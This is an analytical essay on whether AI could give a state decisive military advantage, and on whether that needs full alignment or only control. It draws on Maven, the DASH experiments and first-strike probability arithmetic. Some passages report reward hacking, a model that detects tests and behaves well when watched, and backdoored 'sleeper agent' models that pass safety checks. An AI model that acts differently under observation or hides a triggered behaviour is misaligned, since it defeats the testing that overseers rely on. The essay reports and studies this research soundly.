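# Does decisive military advantage from AI require full alignment, or only reliable control?

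## The question, and the degrees of alignment and control

Large armed forces already use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify objects in drone footage, sort intelligence, draft plans and help with cyber operations. Many people who write about strategy expect the state that leads in AI to gain decisive military advantage, meaning superiority so great that a rival great power, even with nuclear weapons, can neither resist nor credibly retaliate. No current military use of AI comes close to that standard. Whether a future system could meet it depends on how capable the system is and how far its owner can rely on it to do what the owner wants. AI researchers discuss this reliability under the name of alignment, which usually means that a system pursues the objectives people intended for it.

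Opinions differ widely on how much alignment military power needs. Some hold that AI gives its owner no power until somebody has aligned it, because nobody can use a system with its own goals as a tool. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, comes fairly close to this view in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). Developers still find it very hard to train AI on tasks that humans cannot supervise. Barak expects them to learn how, but he thinks AI's capabilities will stay much more limited if they don't. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a milder claim. It argues that military AI was until recently limited mostly by its capabilities, and that as these improve, it will increasingly be limited by trust.

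Others think a state needs only capability it can direct. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on AI in national security, fits this view. It sets the goal of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and does not use the word "alignment".

Another answer is that armies have always fought with unreliable weapons. In 1991, according to CNAS, a timing error in the software of a Patriot battery (an American air-defence missile system) let an incoming Scud through, killing 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. In the 2003 war, American Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. Even after these failures, nobody concluded that the Patriot was militarily useless.

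People in this dispute often misunderstand each other because "reliable", "controlled" and "aligned" mean different things, and a system can be one without being the others. The reason is easier to see with a rough idea of how developers make modern AI models, which they do differently from other software.

### How training produces a model

When conventional software fails, an engineer can go through the rules its programmers wrote and find the one at fault. Testing regimes for weapons developed around this ability.

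The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude contain no such list of rules. Each is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that uses adjustable numbers called parameters, up to trillions of them, to turn an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). At first, the network produces gibberish. During pretraining, developers have it predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. They measure the error in each prediction and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network predicts text well. It has also learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, none of which anyone programmed in by hand.

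Lighter training afterwards makes the network usable as an assistant. Since late 2024, according to CNAS, a growing share of progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which developers give the model tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, score the results, and adjust the parameters to make whatever led to a high score more likely. If an honest solution and a trick that fools the scorer both earn full marks, training makes both more likely.

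Developers can read their own code, but it describes the training, and they can learn very little from it about what a model's trillions of numbers will do together in a new situation. For that they rely mostly on tests, which cover only the situations somebody thought to include. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and people who monitor this text sometimes find plans to get around an instruction. CNAS warns that training a model to stop writing such plans may only hide the problem. Researchers can also suppress the parts of a network that they associate with a behaviour and watch what changes. These methods help, but they give far less assurance than an engineer gets from tracing explicit rules.

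Several kinds of failure come out of this way of building things, and it is worth separating them early.

A brittle system performs well in familiar conditions but fails when conditions shift or an enemy interferes. A system is unpredictable if its operators cannot tell beforehand what it will do in a given situation, even if its behavior turns out to be fine. A brittle system can be predictable, for example if everyone knows that it fails in fog.

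Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure's designers wanted. In an experiment that CNAS describes, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm ended up placing itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen.

Misalignment means pursuing an objective other than the intended one, rather than failing at the intended one. Reward hacking is one cause, but misalignment can also arise when the reward is correct. Researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses to a coin, which was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand edge. "Get the coin" and "go right" had produced identical behaviour throughout training, so nothing in the training favoured the intended objective.

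The difference between misalignment and incompetence matters in practice to a military buyer. A targeting system that is poor at recognising the right targets improves with more capability, but CNAS points out that if the system has learned to look for the wrong targets, more capability may only make it better at finding them.

### Six conditions, from weakest to strongest

A White House memorandum defines reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. Obedience and full alignment are stronger conditions that go beyond the memorandum. Barak gives a usable account of obedience, and full alignment is the ideal in much research on the subject.

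| Condition | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | The conditions change |
| Robustness | It keeps up its performance when conditions change, including outside those it was built for | It performs well at the wrong task |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives | The objectives leave something out, and nobody can step in later |
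| Controllability | People can monitor what it does and correct it when needed | It needs correcting more often, or faster, than people can manage |
| Obedience | It follows instructions and the intent behind them, in new situations too, and reports honestly on what it did | The instructions are bad, or it carries out good ones badly |
| Full alignment | Its own aims match its operators' in all situations, including those nobody tested or can oversee | It lacks the skill or the knowledge to succeed |

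The conditions run in rough order from requirements on the system's performance, to requirements on the relation between people and the system, to requirements on the system's goals. Meeting a higher condition does not guarantee meeting all the lower ones. A fully aligned system could still perform its task badly, and an operator can switch off a system that nobody has managed to steer.

The official definition of steerability covers a system's "internal behavior" and the objectives it pursues, which is a good part of what researchers mean by alignment. The memorandum's standard therefore goes beyond whether the machines work, even though the memorandum doesn't use the word "alignment". But the definition leaves out the clause about all situations. Steerability is people's ability to direct a system toward a set of objectives they have chosen, so an official could truthfully certify it without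 any view on what the system would do in circumstances that the objectives never covered.

Controllability depends as much on the operators as on the model. Operators need to see what the model is doing, understand it in time, and have a way to intervene that still works when they use it. The same model might be controllable in an office where an analyst reads every answer but uncontrollable in a network where it acts thousands of times an hour.

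Barak asks for much more. His ideal AI does its best to follow the principles, regulations and instructions it receives, in intent as well as wording, in all situations. It must also extend the intent of its instructions sensibly to unforeseen cases. People can probe it and get a faithful picture of its reasoning, observations and choices in as much detail as they like. He does not require it to love humanity, or to be incapable of harm when someone orders harm. He treats intelligence and obedience as independent qualities, so he can speak of "superintelligent tools", systems far beyond human ability that have no goals of their own.

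No one can guarantee that an AI will obey, and Barak does not claim otherwise. He compares the problem to cryptography, where a longer key cuts an attacker's chance of success exponentially, so defenders can get as much safety as they want with modest extra effort. He says it is still unknown whether extra computing power improves obedience at anything like that rate. He worries most about partial success, in which developers align AI well enough to use it and then discover, too late, a rare real-world case where it does great damage. A reader who found even this too hopeful argued in the comments that, under the pressure of a race, developers may deploy systems they have already caught misbehaving, and that a very capable system with hidden aims could look aligned through every check. The second possibility is a real weakness in obedience as a standard, since a system that only pretends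 to obey can produce the same record as an obedient one for a long time.

Full alignment, at the top of the table, is hard to define. Researchers commonly describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for better. Full alignment then means that the machine's function matches the human's closely enough to rank outcomes in the same order. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that worries about deceptive or wrongly generalising models are usually framed as a mismatch between two utility functions, and lists many critics who doubt this framing. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, note that people weigh several values at once, in ways that shift over time, and may behave in ways that fit no utility function. If the operator has no complete ranking of outcomes, the machine has nothing definite to match.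 The claim that military dominance requires full alignment therefore sets a standard that may be impossible to define exactly, let alone test.

The Pentagon's definition of alignment adds to the confusion. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees the department's adoption of AI, defines it in its public lexicon as "a measure of whether artificial intelligence models represent human preferences or values". The definition comes from a keyword list for a language-model test set that Google researchers created. The neighbouring entry, on the "alignment problem", describes answers that fail to match people's moral or aesthetic preferences. Neither entry refers to commanders, orders or missions. A model that shared most people's dislike of killing could fit this definition very well and still be useless for planning a strike.

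### Where the conditions come apart

A guided missile can be reliable without being obedient or aligned. It tracks a target and corrects its own course, and an army can depend on it without asking what it wants. Engineers specified what it should do. When a Patriot shot down the Tornado, investigators had to ask why the system treated a friendly aircraft as a threat, but nobody suspected it of disloyalty. It can be convenient to say that a missile has the goal of hitting its target, but questions of obedience and alignment do not apply to it.

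Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to look for objects in drone video, has lacked robustness. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the programme, told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment that when an American targeting cell began to support Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). Two years later the problem remained. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, cited Bloomberg figures showing that soldiers could identify a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, Maven about 60 per cent, and Maven in snow 30 per cent.

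Those numbers are old and second-hand, and the software has since changed, but the pattern is common. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes an earlier Air Force experiment with a program trained to find a single surface-to-air missile seen at a slant. When asked to find several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right a quarter of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence. "It was confidently wrong," Major General Daniel Simpson said. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, explains that such an algorithm must be trained on whatever variation its users expect in the field, and that even a new background colour can cause errors. This explanation applies best to narrow image recognisers like these.

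Retraining can often fix this sort of brittleness. In 2022 the Americans gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight, and by Manson's account the algorithms soon began to find Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. An army can restore reliability this way if it knows what has changed and has the data and time to retrain, but not if it first encounters the change in combat. In both cases, the classifier has no aim that could conflict with its owner's.

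An AI planner can do exactly what people ask and still misjudge. In a 2025 experiment called DASH-2, the US Air Force had human staff and AI tools work out how to strike a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But some of the software's plans would not have worked, as Major General Robert Claude explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, like choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so they took more expertise to catch. However, according to the U.S. Air Force's own article, *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, the tools were about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development, and in one case a single adjustment would have raised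 the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

Results were much better in the next round, DASH-3, where 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Human staff took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. (The figures come from the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, so the service was evaluating its own experiment, and the 97 per cent is for the best entrant, not the average.) The tools had become more competent between the two rounds. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Korinek and Balwit quote, calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. A planner that picks the wrong sensor can still be aligned by that definition, and more development time was the right remedy for such errors. Anyone who demands near-perfect AI is also setting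 a standard that the people it would assist do not meet, given their 48 per cent.

A capable agent that behaves well only when watched presents the opposite problem. It has the skill, and its test results look excellent. CNAS reports that on some of Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic inhibited the parts of the network that it associated with this suspicion, the model became more prone to misbehave. Sonnet 4.5 is still some way short of a model that turns on its operators whenever they look away, but the finding means that its good results came partly from the testing itself.

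Anthropic's researchers also deliberately trained an extreme case, "sleeper agents", which behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the input and then behave harmfully. These models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment cannot show how often similar behaviour arises unplanned. It does show that a system can pass every reliability test its owner thinks to run and still fail when it matters. Such a system is also less controllable, though the official definition makes this easy to overlook. People can correct only what they notice, and a system like this behaves differently when monitored.

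### Aligned with whom?

From steerability upwards, each condition raises the question of whose objectives count. Korinek and Balwit use this question to distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A directly aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the harm it does to other people. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

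Their clearest example is a man named Mark who builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network. The model works, but it also makes politics more polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a version of what he wanted. If he learns of the polarisation and carries on, the same software is doing what he wants, and the failure is a social one.

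Direct alignment can fail at several points, even when only the operator's interests matter. The operator has to work out what he wants and convey it to the system, which then has to take the right actions. For example, a commander might order the system to keep an enemy fleet out of a strait without adding that he would rather lose the strait than start a nuclear war. A human staff officer would know that without being told. Korinek and Balwit observe that operators have many such goals, which they weigh against each other half-consciously, and that leaving some out becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more capable of pursuing the rest.

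Social alignment can cover a smaller or larger group of people. A company's AI can serve everyone connected with that company while taking business from a rival, and society allows this because competition usually benefits customers. Weapons are a much more extreme case, because they are partly meant to harm people outside the group. An AI that helped one state disarm another might be well aligned with its own government, tolerably aligned with that state's citizens, and catastrophic for everyone else. Direct alignment is what matters for whether AI confers military power, while social alignment matters for whether the result is good.

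Alignment and control can even conflict. Developers have tended to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but CNAS points out that national security work requires people to withhold information, deceive opponents and use force when they have the authority. It is harder to align a model for work in which the right conduct depends on who has authorised what than to train it to be pleasant to everyone. An AI with its own ethical commitments might well refuse to help its government seek dominance. For this reason, Barak doubts that governments would willingly deploy an AI that could disobey like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile alarm to be false.

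The term "operator" is also a simplification. A company trains a military model, a ministry buys it, a unit runs it, and a head of government sits at the top of the chain of command. They do not always want the same thing. The White House, for example, does not want any company to be able to switch off or alter a system that American forces depend on.

### Tools and agents

How much alignment or control a state needs depends heavily on what it hands over to AI. Tool-like use means using AI for a bounded task, with people choosing the goal and deciding what to do with the output. The DASH planners are an example, since officers set the targets and could reject any plan. An autonomous strategic agent is an AI system that receives a broad military or political aim, then chooses and carries out the steps itself over a long period. If a capable enough agent existed, a state could assign it an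 aim such as "Keep the enemy's submarines from threatening us."

Systems vary gradually between these, with no obvious dividing line. Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. They argue that if one gradually makes a simple mechanism into a cleverer and cleverer robot, it does not become an agent at any particular point, but describing it in terms of goals becomes more and more convenient. Official definitions have no clear threshold either. The Chief Digital and AI Office lists several meanings of "agent", including any program that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, which would include much ordinary office software.

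It makes more sense to ask, for any given use, how broad the aim is, how many steps the system takes before a person looks, whether it can act on the world directly or only produce text, and how long it runs. All of these can change while the model stays the same. CNAS describes the pressure to give systems more access: a system that analyses intelligence well becomes more valuable with more data, a good planner becomes more valuable when connected to command systems, and a cyber system works best with direct access to the internet. Each extension may be sensible, but each also removes a restriction that people had relied on instead of trusting the system.

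Korinek and Balwit write that delegation is worthwhile only if the recipient has enough freedom to use superior ability, knowledge or time. An AI planner that must justify every line to a slower human loses most of its advantage in speed. But the same freedom lets the AI do damage if its aims turn out to differ from the state's. A state therefore cannot tightly restrict its AI and still get the full benefit, although how much it gives up will vary greatly by task.

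A system can also drift along the slope without anybody deciding to move it. Maven began as an aid for watching drone video and is now a platform that combines more than 179 data streams. According to GZERO Media (2026), which draws on Manson's reporting, it could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and about 5,000 a day afterwards. The American military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, and formally this remains tool-like use. But 5,000 a day is one target every 17 seconds around the clock, up from one every minute and a half. Many people share the work, so no single officer faces that pace, but Manson finds that the ability to verify or cross-check is quietly eroding.

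## What makes an advantage decisive, and how much reliability that takes

Finding 5,000 targets a day would help almost any army in a conventional war, but it would help much less against an enemy that could respond to battlefield defeat by destroying the winner's cities. Writers on AI often fail to distinguish winning battles from disarming a nuclear power, and sometimes from gaining permanent supremacy over everyone else, though the technology would have to do something quite different to achieve each.

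One side has a battlefield edge when it fights better than the other, for example by finding more targets, losing fewer aircraft, or taking ground with fewer losses. Drones gave Azerbaijan such an edge when it conquered Nagorno-Karabakh, and they have helped Ukraine hold up Russian advances. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, gives both examples in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He expects AI to produce more edges like these, but little more than that against a nuclear-armed state.

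Decisive military advantage is much rarer, because it has to hold even against a rival with nuclear weapons. Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it cannot safely invade and has not stopped the Kim family from building nuclear weapons. Fearon compares war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger party usually won, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

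Lasting dominance also requires that the advantage persist and that its owner turn it into control over what other countries do. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), has a usable definition for China, which would be "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party had lost power entirely or the country was no longer a great power. America's monopoly on the atomic bomb did not do this to the Soviet Union, and it lasted only four years. According to the Modern War Institute, when weather aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe it.

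### A fast leap and the defeat of deterrence

Most claims about decisive advantage concern artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions that ASI would have to meet. It works out what follows from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for ASI, without arguing that ASI will meet those conditions.

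Their first condition is an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. Advantage is relative, so a gradual improvement helps only if rivals fail to make the same improvement a little later. They expect gradual gains to spread across borders, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, which would let other states keep rough parity. Rivals would also see a slow leader coming, with time to steal its work or attack its data centres. A country could in theory pull away on steady gains if everyone left it alone, but they think that unlikely. (The same speed, they add, would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system.)

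To give a decisive advantage, ASI must also take away a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not willingly lose a major city to do so. As long as China can destroy one, American superiority in everything else is not decisive.

The two conditions depend on each other, since a state that sees its deterrent weakening will try to repair it, and speed determines whether it can. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the science would be where people would otherwise have expected it around 2130. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, sensing would be fifty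 years beyond what the submarine's designers might have expected at the end of its life.

That scenario speeds up the science, but somebody still has to build the sensors, put them in the sea and train crews to use them. Fearon stresses that every new weapon needs factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions, made by people who disagree. AI could shorten some of this, especially with automated factories, but there would still be a delay between a laboratory breakthrough and a navy being able to use it, which gives rivals time to copy the work. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), some analysts think espionage could make any lead short-lived. These delays and the risk of espionage make the speed condition hard to meet, but not impossible.

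### Three ways to disarm a nuclear power

Most proposals for defeating deterrence rely on a cyberattack that disables the enemy's nuclear forces, sensors that locate every submarine and mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stops whatever the enemy fires.

A cyberattack could target the communications that carry launch orders, or the weapons themselves, much as the Stuxnet malware damaged Iran's centrifuges. Fearon thinks that cutting communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would also need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored. The defender can separate its systems from outside networks (an "air gap") more strictly than it does now, and can issue printed tables of random codes. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further and says AI would have no reliable way around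 an air gap. This seems too confident if it means that air gaps are safe, because Stuxnet reached machines that had no internet connection. But breaking into one system is much easier than breaking into all of them at once. Some weapons also offer very little to attack. American nuclear missiles generally take no outside signals after launch, partly because a receiver would give an enemy a way in, according to Daryl Press in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a paper for a 2023 symposium in Japan.

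Finding hidden weapons looks more promising, and people have come close before. The United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea for periods of the Cold War, according to the Belfer Center's 2017 policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. But in the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Sensors have multiplied since then, and Press describes AI picking moving targets out of their noisy data.

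AI can also help the side that hides. The Modern War Institute suggests swarms of underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature, and fake images spliced into satellite feeds. Fearon adds that a worried government could station missile submarines in Lake Baikal or Lake Superior, out of reach of enemy navies. He also cites Edward Geist's argument that combining data from so many sensors may be computationally intractable, however good the computer.

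A perfect missile defence is the least likely of the three. Missiles can change course unpredictably and travel with cheap decoys, and nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Fearon asks why a state that could no longer rely on missiles wouldn't smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities along existing drug routes. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defences. An imperfect defence could still matter if a first strike had destroyed nearly all of the enemy's weapons and the defence only had to stop the rest. New American naval radars are 35 times more sensitive than their predecessors, and Press thinks such improvements weaken retaliation in this way but don't make any country invulnerable.

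Fearon's main objection applies to all three routes, separately or together. A disarming attack would need thousands of uncertain steps to succeed while an opponent tried to disrupt them, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. He doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chance of success. His one exception is something like mass mind control, which would create bigger problems than the nuclear balance. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and mention a comparison to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

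That reply is fair against anyone who claims to know the limits of superintelligence, but it doesn't show that a disarming strike is feasible. A more specific weakness in Fearon's case is that some of his countermeasures don't exist yet. Submarines are already at sea and many nuclear systems are disconnected from the internet, but basing submarines in lakes or hiding bombs abroad would take years. If the leap came quickly, the victim would have to rely on the defences it already had.

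### Reliability in attrition and in a disarming strike

How reliable the AI has to be depends on whether its successes add up, as they do in a war of attrition. If a drone hits half the time, a hundred launches produce about fifty hits, and software that raises the rate to 60 per cent adds about ten more. An army can compensate for poor accuracy by buying more drones, so the less reliable drone is the better purchase if it is cheap enough.

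A disarming strike fails unless it destroys all or nearly all of the enemy's weapons. According to Press, those weapons are difficult to find, "and yet you must find them all."

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 300 nuclear targets, counting each silo, launcher, submarine or bomber as one. The attacker knows where they all are and strikes them at the same time. Each strike has the same probability of success, independent of the others, and the whole attack fails if even one weapon survives. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is then the probability of success against one target, raised to the 300th power.

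If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 weapons, the chance that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and on average three survive. At 99.9 per cent per weapon, the chance that none survives rises to about 74 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.983 per cent per weapon, or roughly one failure in 5,800.

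No complex weapon is likely to be that reliable on its own, but the attacker can fire several shots at each target. If each shot works 80 per cent of the time, two shots both fail 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and three all fail 0.8 per cent of the time. The table shows how quickly extra shots help. The last column adds a 5 per cent chance that one fault spoils the whole attack.

| Shots per target, each 80% reliable | Success against one target | Average number of survivors out of 300 | Chance that none survives | The same, with a 5% chance of a shared fault |
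|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 2 | 96% | 12 | less than 0.001% | less than 0.001% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 2.4 | 9.0% | 8.5% |
| 4 | 99.84% | 0.5 | 62% | 59% |
| 5 | 99.968% | 0.1 | 91% | 86% |
| 6 | 99.994% | 0.02 | 98% | 93% |
| 10 | over 99.999% | nearly zero | over 99.99% | just under 95% |

So an attacker can make a strike extremely reliable by firing several moderately reliable weapons at each target. Six shots at each of 300 targets is 1,800 shots. That would take a lot of nuclear warheads, but the number may be manageable if cheap autonomous weapons could destroy the same targets.

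These assumptions favour the attacker. Suppose the defender deploys 300 decoys that look exactly like real weapons. The attacker's 1,800 shots now have to cover 600 objects, three shots each, and the chance of total success falls from 98 per cent to 9 per cent. A single submarine that the attacker doesn't know about makes total success impossible, because the attacker won't fire at it. Missile defence, by contrast, helps the attacker. If every surviving weapon launches one missile and the attacker's defences stop 90 per cent of them, an attacker with 99 per cent success per target escapes retaliation about 74 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

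### Faults that every copy shares

The last column of the table never gets above 95 per cent because it includes a 5 per cent chance that something makes every shot fail together, and that chance stays the same however many shots the attacker fires at each target. Extra shots compensate for independent errors, such as a faulty fuse or a broken fin, but not for a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many units because they all share it.

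Ordinary weapons have shared faults too, but these are a bigger worry with AI because an army might run ten thousand copies of one model with identical parameters. If a camouflage pattern fools one copy, it will probably fool the rest. The copies won't always fail together, because they process different scenes, and a mistake about one blurred image may affect only one copy. To fail as a group, they need a common cause, such as weather missing from the training data, corrupted data that reaches all of them, or a trick that the enemy has discovered.

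Weisiger expects an early military AI to have blind spots that a motivated adversary could find and exploit, even if the AI outperformed people on average. That average performance would tempt a government to rely on it everywhere.

A wrong objective can also be a shared fault. If training has given a model an objective that leads it to hold back or do something else in a real nuclear attack, every copy is likely to have it. The calculation is the same whether the cause is a software bug, an enemy decoy or the model's own goals. An attacker who wants 95 per cent confidence must keep the total probability of all such faults in this one operation below 5 per cent, and somewhat lower in practice to leave room for independent errors. This requires much less than full alignment, which covers every situation, but much more than a good average score in tests.

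To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon fails less often than one time in 5,800, engineers would need about 17,500 trials in a row without a failure. Redundancy lets them avoid this, because they need only show that each weapon works 80 per cent of the time, which takes a modest number of trials. But this relies on the weapons failing independently, which tests of single weapons cannot establish. To show with the same confidence that a shared fault spoils fewer than one attack in twenty, the military would need 59 realistic rehearsals of the entire attack, all free of shared faults. None of these rehearsals would include the enemy's actual defences, and a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test could pass them all.

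The obvious remedy is to use different AIs, rather than one AI commanding several kinds of weapon. If either of two AIs could carry out the whole attack alone, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a disabling fault, both would fail only 0.25 per cent of the time. Developers would have to build them with different data, sensors and methods. Even then, the two might share more weaknesses than anyone realised, since many AI models learn from much the same text and images.

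### Published estimates of a first strike

Some published work seems to contradict this, because it found disarming strikes feasible with ordinary engineering. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) claimed that the United States was close to being able to disarm the long-range nuclear forces of Russia and China. MAD, or mutual assured destruction, is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Mother Jones (2006) reported that the American strike in their model destroyed the entire Russian arsenal, even though the model assumed that American weapons would be much less accurate and reliable than planners should expect.

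Redundancy can produce that result, as the table shows. The result also depended on surprise. They thought that a peacetime attack had a reasonable chance of success, but that an attack on an alerted Russian force would probably fail. After an alert, bombers take off, launchers leave their bases and submarines put to sea, so the attacker's chances worsen against many targets at once, which is a common-mode failure that doesn't involve AI. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a sceptical reply, points out that the claim covers every Russian launcher, and that nuclear primacy remained elusive throughout the Cold War.

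Technology has since moved in the attacker's favour. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that new technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. Counterforce means attacking the enemy's weapons rather than its cities. In their Belfer Center brief, they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. They conclude that plausible strikes could eliminate 200 such silos.

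If each warhead has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, sending one to each of 200 silos would leave about twenty standing. Sending two to each would leave two on average, with a 13 per cent chance of leaving none. Sending three would leave none 82 per cent of the time. At that reliability, an attacker needs the third warhead to have a good chance of destroying every silo. For most of the nuclear age attackers could not use a third, because the explosion of one warhead could wreck the next on its way in, so planners sent two at most. Press explains that greater accuracy has much reduced this problem. He thinks this has made complete strikes against large sets of targets possible for the first time since the 1950s. He estimates that two warheads from land-based missiles now destroy a silo 96 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent in 1985. The current figure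 implies 80 per cent for each warhead, if they are independent.

No one has tested these models in war, but they show that a disarming strike doesn't need near-perfect components. They are most persuasive about silos, which are large, fixed and easy to locate. Lieber and Press still call finding mobile forces a major challenge. They believe powerful countries can protect their arsenals if they make the effort, while weaker ones will struggle. AI might therefore help disarm a small nuclear state well before it could disarm a great power.

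Accurate weapons have solved much of the problem of destroying targets once they are found. AI would contribute most to finding mobile targets, but shared errors are also most likely there, because if one model misreads the sensor data, a whole class of weapons could escape every shot.

### Whether a probable strike would be enough

An attacker might not need a 95 per cent chance of destroying all its enemy's weapons. A government that learned the chance was 74 per cent might give in without fighting. On this view, those who demand near certainty misunderstand how coercion works.

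Press describes a long dispute between optimists and pessimists about deterrence. Optimists think even a small chance of nuclear retaliation will stop almost any rational attacker. If they are right, a 74 per cent chance of success is far too low to justify an attack, because it carries a 26 per cent chance of losing at least one city. Pessimists reply that deterrence also has to work against leaders who are enraged or desperate. Nearly all nuclear states have sided with the pessimists in planning their own forces, insisting on being certain they could retaliate. China was long the exception, but it too is now building such a force. Governments would thus feel threatened by a rival with a 74 per cent chance of success, even though most of them would never dare to attack at those odds themselves.

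Some attackers might tolerate limited losses. With 99.9 per cent success against each of 300 weapons, the chance that at most one survives is 96 per cent, compared with a 74 per cent chance that none does. Weisiger doubts that rational policymakers would accept even this, since one successful nuclear attack could be intolerable. The more serious difficulty is that a shared fault could leave most of the 300 weapons intact, rather than just one, in the hands of a government that had just been attacked.

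In a crisis, a state whose strike would probably, but not certainly, succeed might still win concessions over a disputed island or a trade route, where the other side has less reason to risk its existence. When the survival of the state is at stake, the weaker side can keep raising the risk, as in Fearon's auction. It can also send its submarines to sea, put its missiles on alert or let local commanders launch without orders from the capital. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire even if the fear were unjustified. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, similarly argues that in AI development itself, what leaders believe a rival's AI will soon be able to do may matter more than what it can do.

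The objection is partly right, because a state can gain leverage from an attack that would probably work, or that its rival only thinks would work. But the rival can still credibly retaliate, so this leverage is not decisive advantage as defined here. The attacker also cannot prove its odds of success to anyone, including itself, without attacking.

### From military victory to lasting dominance

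Some advocates of an American lead hope for much more than leverage. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies might turn AI superiority into an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving the United States without an equal.

Weisiger doubts that military superiority would produce such a result, even if one country somehow gained a reliable nuclear monopoly. The United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of firepower, and nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents with no nuclear weapons. He adds that people who suspected an occupier's messages of being AI propaganda might resist it more fiercely. In these past wars, the stronger side limited what it was willing to do, so they are weaker evidence about a government prepared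 to threaten anything. But a government that wanted to run a conquered country rather than destroy it would face much the same problem.

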